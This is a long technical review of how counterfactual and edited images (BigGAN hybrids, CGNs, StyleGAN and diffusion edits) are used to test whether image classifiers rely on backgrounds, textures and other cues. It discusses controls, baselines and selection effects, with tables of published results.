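A CGN can randomise only the cues that have their own network. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the data contain another misleading cue. In the training images of the three datasets of digits, they always gave 0 to 4 thin strokes and 5 to 9 thick ones. They also tested hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. Their method, CONIC, learns to change one chosen property of an existing image while keeping another fixed.

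| Training | Coloured digits | Double-coloured digits | Wildlife digits | Blond men in CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| IRM | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| With CGN images | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| With CONIC images | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

CGN training clearly helped only on the Wildlife digits. On coloured digits and faces it did slightly worse than ordinary training, though both differences are within the reported spread between runs. IRM did better than the CGN on all four datasets, whereas the CGN had done better in the original comparison.

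Thickness probably explains much of the weak result on digits. In a CGN, thickness is part of the mask, so a thin 3 stays thin when its colour changes. A classifier trained on such images can still use thickness to narrow the ten digits to five. The CelebA test is even further from what the CGN was built for, because hair colour and sex do not correspond to shape, texture and background.

Reddy and colleagues gave their own method, CONIC, more information than the CGN they compared it with. CONIC learns from labels for the properties it changes, such as hair colour, while a CGN needs only class labels. CONIC also trained faster, taking between one and three minutes for one property of the digits, compared with over 100 minutes for the CGN.

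A later survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), attributes the CGN's heavy computation and limited generality to its use of BigGAN. BigGAN is largely responsible for the computation on ImageNet. But the CGNs for digits have the same difficulty with thickness without using BigGAN, so a better generator wouldn't remove it. The experimenter would still have to know about the misleading cue in advance and either add a network for it or collect the labels that CONIC requires.

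## When a result on generated images holds for photographs

Sauer and Geiger trained their ImageNet classifiers partly on generated images, but tested them on photographs and on pictures made from photographs. Flaws in the generator could spoil the training, but they couldn't make the tests misleading. They could in the koala and teddy bear experiment, because BigGAN made the test pictures. Anyone who wants to know how a classifier handles photographs of toys in trees has to infer it from results on generated images.

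Suppose a classifier labels a generated teddy bear "teddy" but stops doing so when an experimenter replaces the room behind it with a tree. One could argue from this that the classifier relies on backgrounds.

1. The edit changed only the background.
2. The edited image still has a definite correct class.
3. The classifier responds to generated images as it does to photographs.
4. The edits resemble changes that matter in photographs.
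5. Therefore, the classifier relies on the background when it labels photographs.

### Did the edit change only one cue?

Swapping BigGAN channels can give the teddy bear a koala's grey fur along with the koala's tree, and either could lead a classifier to output "koala".

There are standard ways to measure the quality of such edits. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) starts from three axioms that counterfactuals satisfy in every causal model. Let x be an image, p its properties, such as a digit's identity and colour, and p* the properties that the edit should give it. The editing method f turns x into a new image, and d is the distance between two images.

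| Measure | What the experimenter does | What the experimenter computes |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Requests no change | d(x, f(x, p, p)) |
| Effectiveness | Requests a change | The difference between p* and the properties of f(x, p, p*) |
| Reversibility | Requests a change, then requests the old properties again | d(x, f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p)) |

Monteiro and colleagues tried several methods on coloured digits, including two deliberately bad ones: one that returned every image unchanged, and one that ignored the input and generated a new image with the requested properties. The middle column below shows how often a separate network recognised the digit that the edit should have produced.

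| Method | Composition error | Requested digit recognised | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the input | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

Returning the input unchanged gives perfect scores on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the measures can't show which of two methods is better unless one scores better on all three. Neither the autoencoder nor the GAN scores better on all three in this table.

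The same experiments show how correlations in the training data cause leaks. When digit and colour were independent in the training data, one autoencoder could change the digit with an error in hue of 1.5 points out of 100, most of it probably measurement error. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours, the error rose to 14.2 points, because the autoencoder couldn't change a digit without also changing its colour. Koalas and trees are correlated in photographs too, so it is reasonable to worry that changing the scene in BigGAN also changes the animal.

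Testing composition and reversibility reveals little about hybrids, because BigGAN always produces the same output from the same input. Copying an image's own channel values back into it changes nothing, and restoring the stored values after a swap brings back the original exactly. Changing a CGN image's label and then changing it back also restores the original exactly.

These measures matter more when the experimenter starts from a photograph and has to find a latent for it. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) had a GAN repeatedly reproduce celebrity photographs without requesting any change, and the GAN noticeably altered the faces and backgrounds. A classifier might therefore change its answer before the experimenter has edited anything.

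Melistas and colleagues consider the axiom-based measures necessary but not sufficient. They add realism and minimality (how well an edit leaves other properties unchanged), and they drop reversibility because some edits can't be undone. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), a later paper on diffusion models, reports the same four measures. For hybrids and CGN images, effectiveness and minimality are the informative ones.

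Effectiveness is usually the hardest to measure without bias, according to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), because it ideally requires a perfect test of whether the edit succeeded. In practice, researchers use another trained network instead. This is nearly circular when the goal is to test classifiers, because a network that checks whether the toy is still a teddy bear may itself rely on the tree.

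Monteiro and colleagues measured this problem with digits. A checking network recognised 99.2% of digits when trained on images in which colour was independent of the digit, but only 90.7% when trained on images in which colour mostly matched the digit. Resampling the second training set to make colour and digit independent raised the figure to 96.7%.

A simpler control for a background edit is to outline the object in the original picture, measure how much the pixels inside the outline change, and discard hybrids in which they change too much. A CGN is designed so that a background edit leaves pixels unchanged wherever the mask is 1. Shape and texture edits have no equally simple check, because both cues occupy the same pixels.

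Strictly limiting unwanted changes can also make the intended edit less effective. In one experiment on faces, Monteiro and colleagues held fixed either all 42 sets of latent variables that a network had inferred from a photograph or only eight of them. Edits to the smile scored 0.85 for effectiveness with all 42 fixed, where 1 is perfect. With eight fixed, they scored 0.93, but the composition error was nearly six times as large. Similarly, an experimenter who swaps very few BigGAN channels may preserve the teddy bear but fail to produce a tree.

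### Does the edited image have a correct class?

Besserve and colleagues' "teddy-koala" has the texture of a toy and the colour of a koala, and I would still call it a teddy bear. If a swap also gave it a koala's round ears and broad black nose, it would look like a toy koala. ImageNet has no separate class for toy koalas, so "teddy" and "koala" would both be defensible answers.

This uncertainty matters most to someone who wants to count errors, since measuring reliance doesn't require a correct label.

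The natural way to find the correct class is to ask people. In the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, when people's answers matched either cue, they nearly always matched the shape, which suggests that most people would call a strawberry-textured ostrich an ostrich. But Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which texture such images contained, so the texture label that an experimenter gives the generator may not correspond to anything people can recognise. Dunn and colleagues collected human votes on their perturbed BigGAN pictures.

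Asking people whether an image looks real doesn't test whether it has a clear class. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) showed people a face beside an edited version of it, asked them to pick the edited one, and found the two perceptually indistinguishable. A flawless picture of a toy koala could pass this kind of test, but its class would still be unclear.

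Majority votes can hide this kind of doubt. Suppose 60% of people would call a particular hybrid a teddy bear and 40% would call it a koala. A majority of a five-person panel will choose "teddy bear" 68% of the time, and the picture will then be labelled in the test as a definite teddy bear. Recording how many people gave each answer would be better.

A suitable study would show people a mix of hybrids and unedited pictures and offer "teddy", "koala", "both" and "neither" as answers. For pictures on which nearly everyone agrees, the experimenter can count the classifier's errors. For the rest, it would be fairer to compare the classifier's probabilities with the proportion of people who gave each answer.

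People also use the scene to recognize objects, so a second group should see each object cut out on a plain background. If they call the toy a koala even without the tree, the edit has probably changed the toy itself, so the picture can't isolate the effect of the background.

### Photographs and BigGAN images

A classifier trained on photographs may have trouble with generated images for reasons unrelated to backgrounds, such as smeared fur or a missing eye. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested how well BigGAN's images can replace photographs in training. They swapped every ImageNet training photograph for a BigGAN-deep image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on photographs. They did the same with images from VQ-VAE-2, a generator based on variational autoencoders, and with copies of the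 training photographs that VQ-VAE-2 had compressed and reconstructed.

| Training images, 256 by 256 pixels | Top-1 accuracy on photographs | Top-5 accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| Generated by BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| Generated by VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| Photographs reconstructed by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 89.46% |

With BigGAN images, top-1 accuracy fell by 30 points, or about 42% of its original value, and top-5 accuracy by about 28%. (The abstract has these two percentages the wrong way round.)

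Accuracy also differed widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. The classifier trained on BigGAN images recognised none of the test photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For six classes, including strawberries and African elephants, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on photographs. An experimenter should therefore check each class before using it in a test. A classifier's response to a generated balloon in an unusual scene, for example, would be poor evidence of how it treats photographs of balloons.

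These figures apply to one trained generator. *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) reports a top-1 accuracy of 9.2% for a separately trained BigGAN at 128 by 128 pixels, while Ravuri and Vinyals got 40.6% with BigGAN-deep at that size. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.2% for a diffusion model with larger images. The gap between photographs and BigGAN images therefore doesn't hold for generated images in general.

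Ravuri and Vinyals also worked in the opposite direction. They trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on photographs, whereas the premise concerns classifiers trained on photographs and tested on generated images. A generator that produced one perfect picture of each class would do badly in their experiment, because a classifier can't learn a class from a single picture. But a classifier trained on photographs might label all its pictures correctly.

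Their results with truncation differ greatly between the two directions. At the strongest truncation they tried, a classifier trained on photographs labelled BigGAN's images with great confidence, giving them an Inception Score of 339, slightly above the 332 of real photographs. But a ResNet-50 trained on the same images recognised only 5.1% of photographs. The images that worked best for training had an Inception Score of 109.

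The low accuracy in the main experiment may therefore come more from missing variety than from visible flaws. Results with VQ-VAE-2 give some support for this. Passing photographs through that network lowered accuracy by only 3 points, while replacing them with newly generated images lowered it by another 15. BigGAN's flaws could be different, and Ravuri and Vinyals made no reconstructions with it.

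The votes that Dunn and colleagues collected on unedited BigGAN pictures are more direct evidence about the premise itself. The sample contained only pictures that the classifier had labelled as the intended class, and people rejected more than a quarter of them. A classifier can evidently recognise the intended class in generated images that people find unconvincing. Because of how the pictures were selected, the sample couldn't show whether the classifier also fails on pictures that people find clear.

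### Separating the generator from the edit

Each classifier needs a baseline test on unedited images from the same generator, made with the same latents and labels as the edited ones.

| Classifier | Photographs | Unedited generated images | Edited generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Q | 80% | 72% | 56% |

If we compare the edited images with photographs, P loses 30 points and Q loses 24, so P seems to rely more on the background. But the total loss has two parts:

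photographs − edited = (photographs − unedited) + (unedited − edited)

P's accuracy falls by 30 points in total, 20 because of the generator and 10 because of the changed background. Q's falls by 24 points, 8 because of the generator and 16 because of the changed background. Q has the smaller total drop and the higher accuracy on edited images (56% against 50%), so it would look better on either measure, even though changing the background affects it more.

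Damage to the image may still cause part of the edit's effect. An experimenter can measure that part with a sham edit, which uses the same procedure but keeps the same kind of background. In BigGAN, this could mean swapping the scene channels between two teddy bears that both sit indoors. In a CGN, it means drawing a new latent for the background network and keeping its label. For photographs, the images that Xiao and colleagues made by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the object's own class serve the same purpose.

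Suppose that P scores 55% after the sham edit and Q scores 70%. Then P loses five points to the procedure and five to the change of scene, while Q loses two to the procedure and fourteen to the change of scene. The sham edit may not account for all the damage done by the procedure, because two indoor teddy bear scenes probably fit together better than a teddy bear and a koala's tree. People's judgements of the finished images can help detect the remaining damage.

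Dash and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a face is attractive. Their method encodes a photograph and generates a new face from the encoding. They compared the classifier's predictions for the edited face and for a reconstruction without the edit, so that reconstruction errors would affect both images. The classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces. The necklace result is also a useful control, because it suggests that editing a face doesn't by itself change the classifier's prediction.

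### Combinations that do not occur

The harm from a classifier's error depends on how often the combination of features in the image occurs in photographs. Nobody will ever photograph an ostrich with the skin of a strawberry, so a classifier that calls it a strawberry has made a mistake that might never affect anyone. If a classifier mislabels 40% of images with combinations found in 5% of photographs, those errors affect 2% of photographs. If the combinations are found in one photograph in 10,000, the errors affect 0.004%.

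Conversely, BigGAN's images may lack variation that occurs in photographs. The results of Ravuri and Vinyals suggest that they lack much of it, since a classifier trained on BigGAN's images recognises fewer than half of photographs. An experimenter could generate a million edited images of teddy bears and still have few of the poses, lighting conditions and partly hidden toys found in family photographs.

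Sauer and Geiger make unnatural images to separate cues that normally occur together. Their example is a purple cow on the moon, which a classifier should still label "cow". Such rare combinations are useful because, as with the stars and moons, only images that break the usual pairing can reveal which cue the classifier uses.

I find this convincing for a limited conclusion. If changing only the skin turns "ostrich" into "strawberry", the texture must have influenced the answer. But, as with the cue-conflict images, this doesn't show that the classifier needs feather texture to recognise an ordinary ostrich.

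Realism can conflict with the need to vary cues separately. Melistas and colleagues show an edit that turns a man into a woman and leaves the beard, and they treat it as an error because it ignores the causal link between sex and beards. But someone testing whether a classifier uses beards to identify men needs that kind of image.

Generators do worst on combinations missing from their training data. When Monteiro and colleagues gave one digit in a hundred a random colour, their autoencoder's hue error fell from 14.2 points to 3.9, and resampling the data to make digit and colour independent reduced it to 3.1. Without any random colours, resampling reduced the error only to 7.5 points, because it can't add combinations that the data lacks.

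ImageNet probably contains a few images of toys in trees but none of ostriches with strawberry skin. BigGAN may therefore be able to separate some objects from their scenes, but giving an ostrich strawberry skin requires something like the CGN's composer.

A good control is to order the edits by how plausible they are. For example, the edits could place an ostrich on dry grass, then on a beach, then in a car park, and finally on the seabed. If the classifier changes its answer at the beach, the result is relevant to photographs that people might take. If it changes only on the seabed, the test shows that the background can influence the classifier but provides little evidence about ordinary use. Bersch and colleagues' ranking of backgrounds is a similar control for pasted objects.

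### When a ranking survives a flawed generator

Another defence is that researchers often want to compare classifiers rather than estimate exact error rates. All the classifiers receive the same images, with the same flaws, such as a badly drawn paw. If the flaws lower every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

But the same images can affect classifiers differently. In the invented example, P lost 20 points because of the generator and Q only 8, which reversed the ranking by total loss. Measuring the loss from the unedited generated images removes this problem, but a classifier may still rely on backgrounds to a different extent in generated images than in photographs.

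BigGAN's weakness with large-scale structure is a specific reason to expect this. If a classifier normally recognises teddy bears by the arrangement of their parts, that cue may be unreliable in BigGAN's images, and the classifier may use the scene more than it would in a photograph. The test would then exaggerate its reliance on backgrounds, even with a perfect edit and the right baseline. This is less likely for a classifier that uses plush texture.

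Write e for the loss that an edit would cause in photographs and δ for the amount that the generator adds to or subtracts from it. The measured difference between Q and P is

(e_Q − e_P) + (δ_Q − δ_P)

In the example without the sham edit, the gap is 16 − 10 = 6 points. Q is really the more reliant classifier if the generator inflates Q's loss by less than 6 points more than it inflates P's. A ranking based on a 30-point gap would hold under much larger distortions, while one based on a 1-point gap could easily be an artefact.

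The distortions are likely to differ most between classifiers when one of them resembles a network that helped shape the images. For example, VGG16 influenced the CGN textures, so comparing it with another classifier on them might not be neutral. Researchers commonly judge generators by the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, both of which depend on an Inception classifier. If they use these scores to choose a generator or truncation setting, the images may suit Inception networks better than other networks. Such comparisons therefore call for caution, although the published rankings may still be correct.

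One experiment suggests that rankings can stay much the same even when the measurement is flawed. Monteiro and colleagues ranked methods for editing digits twice, first using good networks to check the results and then using networks trained on biased data, and the order changed only slightly. However, they ranked generators rather than classifiers, and the flaw was in the networks that judged them. Rankings of classifiers can be less stable, as Kim and colleagues found when they changed the images used to measure a preference for shape.

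The value of δ can't be calculated from generated images alone, so the best check is a smaller test of the same classifiers on objects cut from photographs and pasted onto matching and random backgrounds. The experimenter can then compare the two rankings. Pasted images have different flaws from BigGAN's hybrids, so if Q loses more than P in both tests, a shared artefact is an unlikely explanation. If the order reverses, the experimenter has to find out which set of flaws is responsible before claiming that either classifier relies more on backgrounds.

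## The same tests with StyleGAN and diffusion models

Many generators newer than BigGAN can edit a real photograph, so experimenters no longer have to start from a random latent. Researchers use them for two purposes and call the resulting images counterfactual in both cases.

### Counterfactual tests and counterfactual explanations

In a counterfactual test, the experimenter chooses a cue beforehand, such as the background, changes it and records the classifier's answer. In a counterfactual explanation, a program instead searches for a small change to the image that makes the classifier give a different answer, and people then look at what the program changed. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual requirements: the change should flip the answer, keep the image close to the original and modify as few features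 as possible.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) edited a photograph of a prairie chicken, a North American grassland bird. Before the edit, a ResNet-50 gave the right class a probability of 0.87. The edit removed the dry grass and left the bird almost unchanged, and the probability fell to 0.01. By this test, the classifier relies heavily on the grass.

Suppose we instead want an explanation of what would have to change for the classifier to answer "partridge". Augustin and colleagues penalise changes outside the object when they generate explanations, so their search would probably change the plumage but not the grass. Someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the classifier relies only on the bird. Qiao and colleagues impose a similar limit by penalising changes to features that correlate with the label but don't determine it. They accept that a classifier may use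 such features, but argue that changing them often gives no meaningful explanation.

The results can differ even if the search can change everything. Suppose a classifier labels an image "prairie chicken" whenever 3p + 2g is above 3.5, where p measures how typical the plumage is and g how grassy the scene is. Both are 1 in the photograph, for a score of 5. Lowering p by 0.5 is enough to flip the label, while g would have to fall by 0.75, so a search for the smallest total change alters only the plumage. But removing the grass completely lowers the score to 3, which also flips the label. The explanation shows the smallest change that flips the label, and other cues may matter too.

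### StylEx and attributes that move a classifier

StylEx is an explanation method built on StyleGAN2. This generator turns its latent into a long list of style numbers that control the channels in each layer. A single number often controls one visible property, such as the width of a cat's pupils.

StylEx first trains a generator for the classifier under study. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator learns to recreate the photograph from that list and the classifier's output. Training penalises visible differences between the original and the recreation, and differences in the classifier's output for the two. The generator therefore has to reproduce even small details that affect that output.

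A second program then searches the style numbers. To explain the answer "cat", it takes pictures that the classifier does not label as cats, shifts each style number up and down, and measures the average change in the score for "cat". It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures on which that number had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. The style numbers it finds later therefore tend to affect the score on pictures where the earlier ones had little effect.

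The program doesn't name the attributes, so people have to recognise them. In a user study, participants watched animations of attributes changing and had to match the animations that showed the same attribute. For a cat and dog classifier, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% when the attributes were ones an earlier method had found in an ordinary StyleGAN2.

Once StylEx has found an attribute, an experimenter can run a counterfactual test by changing that attribute in new photographs and recording the classifier's outputs. The photographs should be new because the search chose the attribute for its large effect on the first set, and the effect may be smaller on others. A larger practical problem is that every new classifier needs its own generator.

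*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* avoids this retraining. The user types a list of attributes, and CLIP, which relates images to text, helps find a direction for each one in an existing StyleGAN. The program then searches for how far to move along that direction to change the classifier's output most. The user still chooses which cue to change, as in a test, but the size of the change is found by a search, as in an explanation.

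To check the method, the experimenters trained a classifier to judge age from faces, using photographs in which young people nearly always had a fringe and older people did not. The method correctly ranked the fringe as the most influential attribute.

### DiG-IN and guidance by the classifier

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, often following a text prompt. Augustin and colleagues use Stable Diffusion with a procedure that adds no further randomness, so the starting noise and the text inputs determine the image. They compute the gradient of the classifier's output back through all the steps and use it to adjust both. This works with any classifier whose gradients can be computed, without retraining the generator.

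For explanations, the search maximises a quantity that we can simplify to

log p(y | x) − w‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the edited image, y is the class that the classifier should now choose, and w sets the strength of the penalty. S is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to changes in the background. The full version adds a similar penalty on a compressed encoding of the image. In one example, the search turned a magpie into a robin, and the classifier gave the robin class a probability of 0.99.

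The same program can search for images on which two classifiers disagree. Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with an adversarially trained one, maximising the adversarially trained network's confidence minus the ordinary network's. They started from generated pictures that both networks usually recognised. In one example, a koala kept its shape but gained a smooth, cartoon-like surface. The ordinary network's probability for "koala" fell from 0.96 to 0.00, while the adversarially trained network's rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

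They take this to confirm that adversarially trained networks have a shape bias. The visible loss of texture supports that, but the comparison favours the adversarially trained network because ordinary networks are easy to fool with tiny pixel changes. The search may have used some of these changes as well as smoothing the fur. Testing both networks on koala images smoothed by an ordinary image filter would separate the two effects.

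The prairie chicken edit came from a third use of the program. Earlier researchers had labelled certain neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 as responding to something other than the object. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that lowered one such neuron's activation, this time penalising changes to the object, and the dry grass disappeared. Another neuron responded to sand, and lowering its activation reduced the probability of "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04.

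These drops are larger than the visible change alone would cause. The classifier computes its class scores directly from these neurons, so forcing one of them down can lower the score no matter how the image changes. The grass disappearing is still informative, but a stricter test would remove the grass with an editor that has no access to the classifier.

One of their findings did hold for photographs. They searched for errors in a CLIP classifier that was not trained on ImageNet and labels a picture by comparing it with the class names. The search produced images of stone bridges that CLIP labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP gave the same wrong label to 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation photographs.

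### Editing the background around a mask

The most direct successor to the BigGAN background swap starts from a photograph and a mask of the object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes and made eleven edited versions of each, five of them with changes to the background. At every denoising step, they let a diffusion model redraw the surroundings and then put the animal back:

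xₜ₋₁ = M ⊙ xᵒ + (1 − M) ⊙ xᵇ

M is the mask, xᵒ is the original animal with that step's level of noise, and xᵇ is the new background. This applies the CGN's composer many times instead of once, so the diffusion model can fit the scenery to the animal.

They steered the background towards less or more visual complexity, measured by the strength of the frequencies in the image. They also used random backgrounds from other photographs, and backgrounds steered to raise a separate classifier's error. As a control, they added and removed noise without steering the image. The table shows the drop in accuracy for each version, in percentage points.

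| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Control | Simpler | More complex | Random | Steered towards errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 82.0% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 37.9 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 95.4% | 0.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 26.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 96.4% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
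| CLIP without ImageNet training | 80.0% | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 | 36.1 |

More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average across the 16 classifiers in the main comparison. Simplifying the background also lowered every classifier's accuracy, although Li and colleagues had expected objects to be easier to see against simple backgrounds. Perhaps the original backgrounds contained useful information, or the steering damaged the images in a way that the control doesn't reproduce.

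The control matters most for CLIP, where it accounts for about a quarter of the 20-point loss on random backgrounds, compared with about a tenth of ConvNeXt-B's 6-point loss. Neither the last column nor the success rate of Dunn and colleagues' search shows how often ordinary scenes cause errors.

Changing backgrounds this way seems to distort the images less than pasting does. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the original photographs was 15.6 for the random backgrounds, compared with 35.0 for the pasted backgrounds in ImageNet-9. But the method needs a mask for each photograph, and Li and colleagues used only animals because they wanted uncluttered scenes.

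### Changing a few words of a caption

With a mask, the experimenter can change only background, size, position and direction. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) specifies changes in words instead. One network writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object in the scene. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption while trying to preserve everything else. Filters reject caption edits that affect the class.

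The experiment used 15 ImageNet classes, such as "dog sled", for which classifiers are known to depend on context. The reconstructed photographs in the table passed through the same generator with their captions unchanged.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 4.2 |
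| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% | 8.0 |

Reconstruction alone caused almost no drop, so passing a photograph through the generator does not explain the drops. Background edits affected the classifiers' confidence most on average. In one edit, ResNet-50 unexpectedly relied on the breed of the dogs in front of a sled, and missed the sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies.

Some of the drop may come from edits that changed the picture's class. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits and considered the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If a classifier was right about 80% of the other 5% before the edits and wrong about all of them afterward, its accuracy would fall by 4 points. That is most of ResNet-50's drop and nearly all of ConvNeXt's. The sample is small, and a classifier may still give some altered objects their old label, so 4 points is a rough upper limit. The raters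 scored background edits as the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, because the generator sometimes changed the wrong region.

### Prompts and the selection of failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated entire pictures from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack". They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Each prompt produces a new backpack as well as a new scene, so the pictures are not matched pairs. Generating them is like drawing a new latent for every network in a CGN.

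At first, one version of CLIP labelled 94% to 96% of the generated pictures correctly despite their unusual combinations, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only pictures that four reference models all mislabelled, and had people remove those in which the object was unclear. Of the 4,835 pictures that remained, ResNet-101 labelled 12.6% correctly and a large vision transformer 9.3%. Both had scored between 67% and 69% on ImageNet.

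Most of that drop comes from selecting pictures that the reference model gets wrong. Suppose a reference model gets 50 out of 1,000 pictures wrong, and a new model also gets 50 wrong, including 40 of the same pictures. The new model is 95% accurate overall, but only 20% accurate on the reference model's failures. That 20% mainly reflects how much the two models' errors overlap.

Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, and the comparison shows this. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are early vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures.

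| Model | ImageNet | Selected ImageNet photographs | Selected generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on the selected generated pictures, so a low score on the generated set isn't enough to conclude that strange backgrounds or materials caused the errors. The two vision-language models also had an easier task. They chose between the right label and one wrong label, so guessing would have given them 50%.

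Selection is less of a problem if the experimenter chooses a general rule and tests it on new models and new pictures. Karl Li (2026) did this with 40 ImageNet classifiers in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. He cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and paired each kind with a different kind of background. He used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs.

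Their mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the difference. The result covers 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half. The other six were left out because pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds was enough to change these classifiers' accuracy by more than a percentage point. The 6.6-point loss is much smaller than the losses on the selected pictures above, but it is better evidence that backgrounds matter. The images were pasted together, so they don't show whether generated images would give the same result.

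### Vision-language models and current image editors

Counterfactual images are now also used to test the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) had five models answer questions and explain their answers. An image editor then changed a feature mentioned in the explanation, to see whether the model's response changed consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on all three measures across 120 questions.

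A model that always used the background could still do well if it gave the background as its reason, so the ranking doesn't measure how much a model relies on the background. Newer models have also replaced the five in the experiment, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The newest papers are useful here mainly for their controls on the image editor. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, which follow written instructions. It marks the region that should change, then requires enough change inside that region and little outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds a sham edit, which instructs the editor to preserve the content. Only 209 of its 400 candidate edits passed the automatic filters.

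Editing can alter pixels far from the intended change. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) notes that some editing tools pass the whole photograph through a diffusion model's encoder and decoder, including the subject they are supposed to leave unchanged. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used the image model to regenerate the ordinary pictures too, so that they would have the same style as the counterfactual ones.

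The same experiment shows that current generators still produce some combinations unreliably. The experimenters accepted 120 of 135 pictures with an unusual colour (89%), but only 110 of 302 with an unusual number of things (36%). They suggest that the generators tend to produce familiar arrangements, although some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or poorly drawn.

*Inference Dynamics* uses another control that would work with any of these editors. It compares each picture with two other versions, one on a different natural background and one on a neutral background. If both comparisons give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the particular replacement scene.

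### What BigGAN still offers

The newer methods differ from the BigGAN edits mainly in where they start and how precisely they limit the change.

| Method | Starting point | Control over one cue | Main practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN hybrid | Random latent | A person has to find and interpret a suitable module | Searching modules and checking hybrids |
| CGN | Random latent | Exact for the background, wherever the mask is 1 | Training, and unrealistic composites |
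| StylEx | Photograph | One style number, which may affect several properties | A new generator for each classifier |
| Masked diffusion (Li and colleagues) | Photograph | Good for the background | A mask for each object |
| Caption edit (Prabhu and colleagues) | Photograph | A few words, but other parts of the picture may change | Several large networks, and checking the labels |
| Prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | Text | Names one cue and leaves the rest to chance | Checking by people |

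Methods that edit photographs produce clearly more realistic images. Raters gave the caption edits 4.2 out of 5 for realism, whereas people in the study by Dunn and colleagues rejected more than a quarter of the unedited BigGAN pictures. Starting from a photograph also makes it easier to argue that a classifier responds to the test images as it would to photographs, because one image in each pair is an unedited photograph.

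Cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer BigGAN. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits with Qwen-Image-3.0, a commercial service, succeeded. The attempts took 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit. BigGAN can still produce an image in a single pass, but someone has to find a useful module first.

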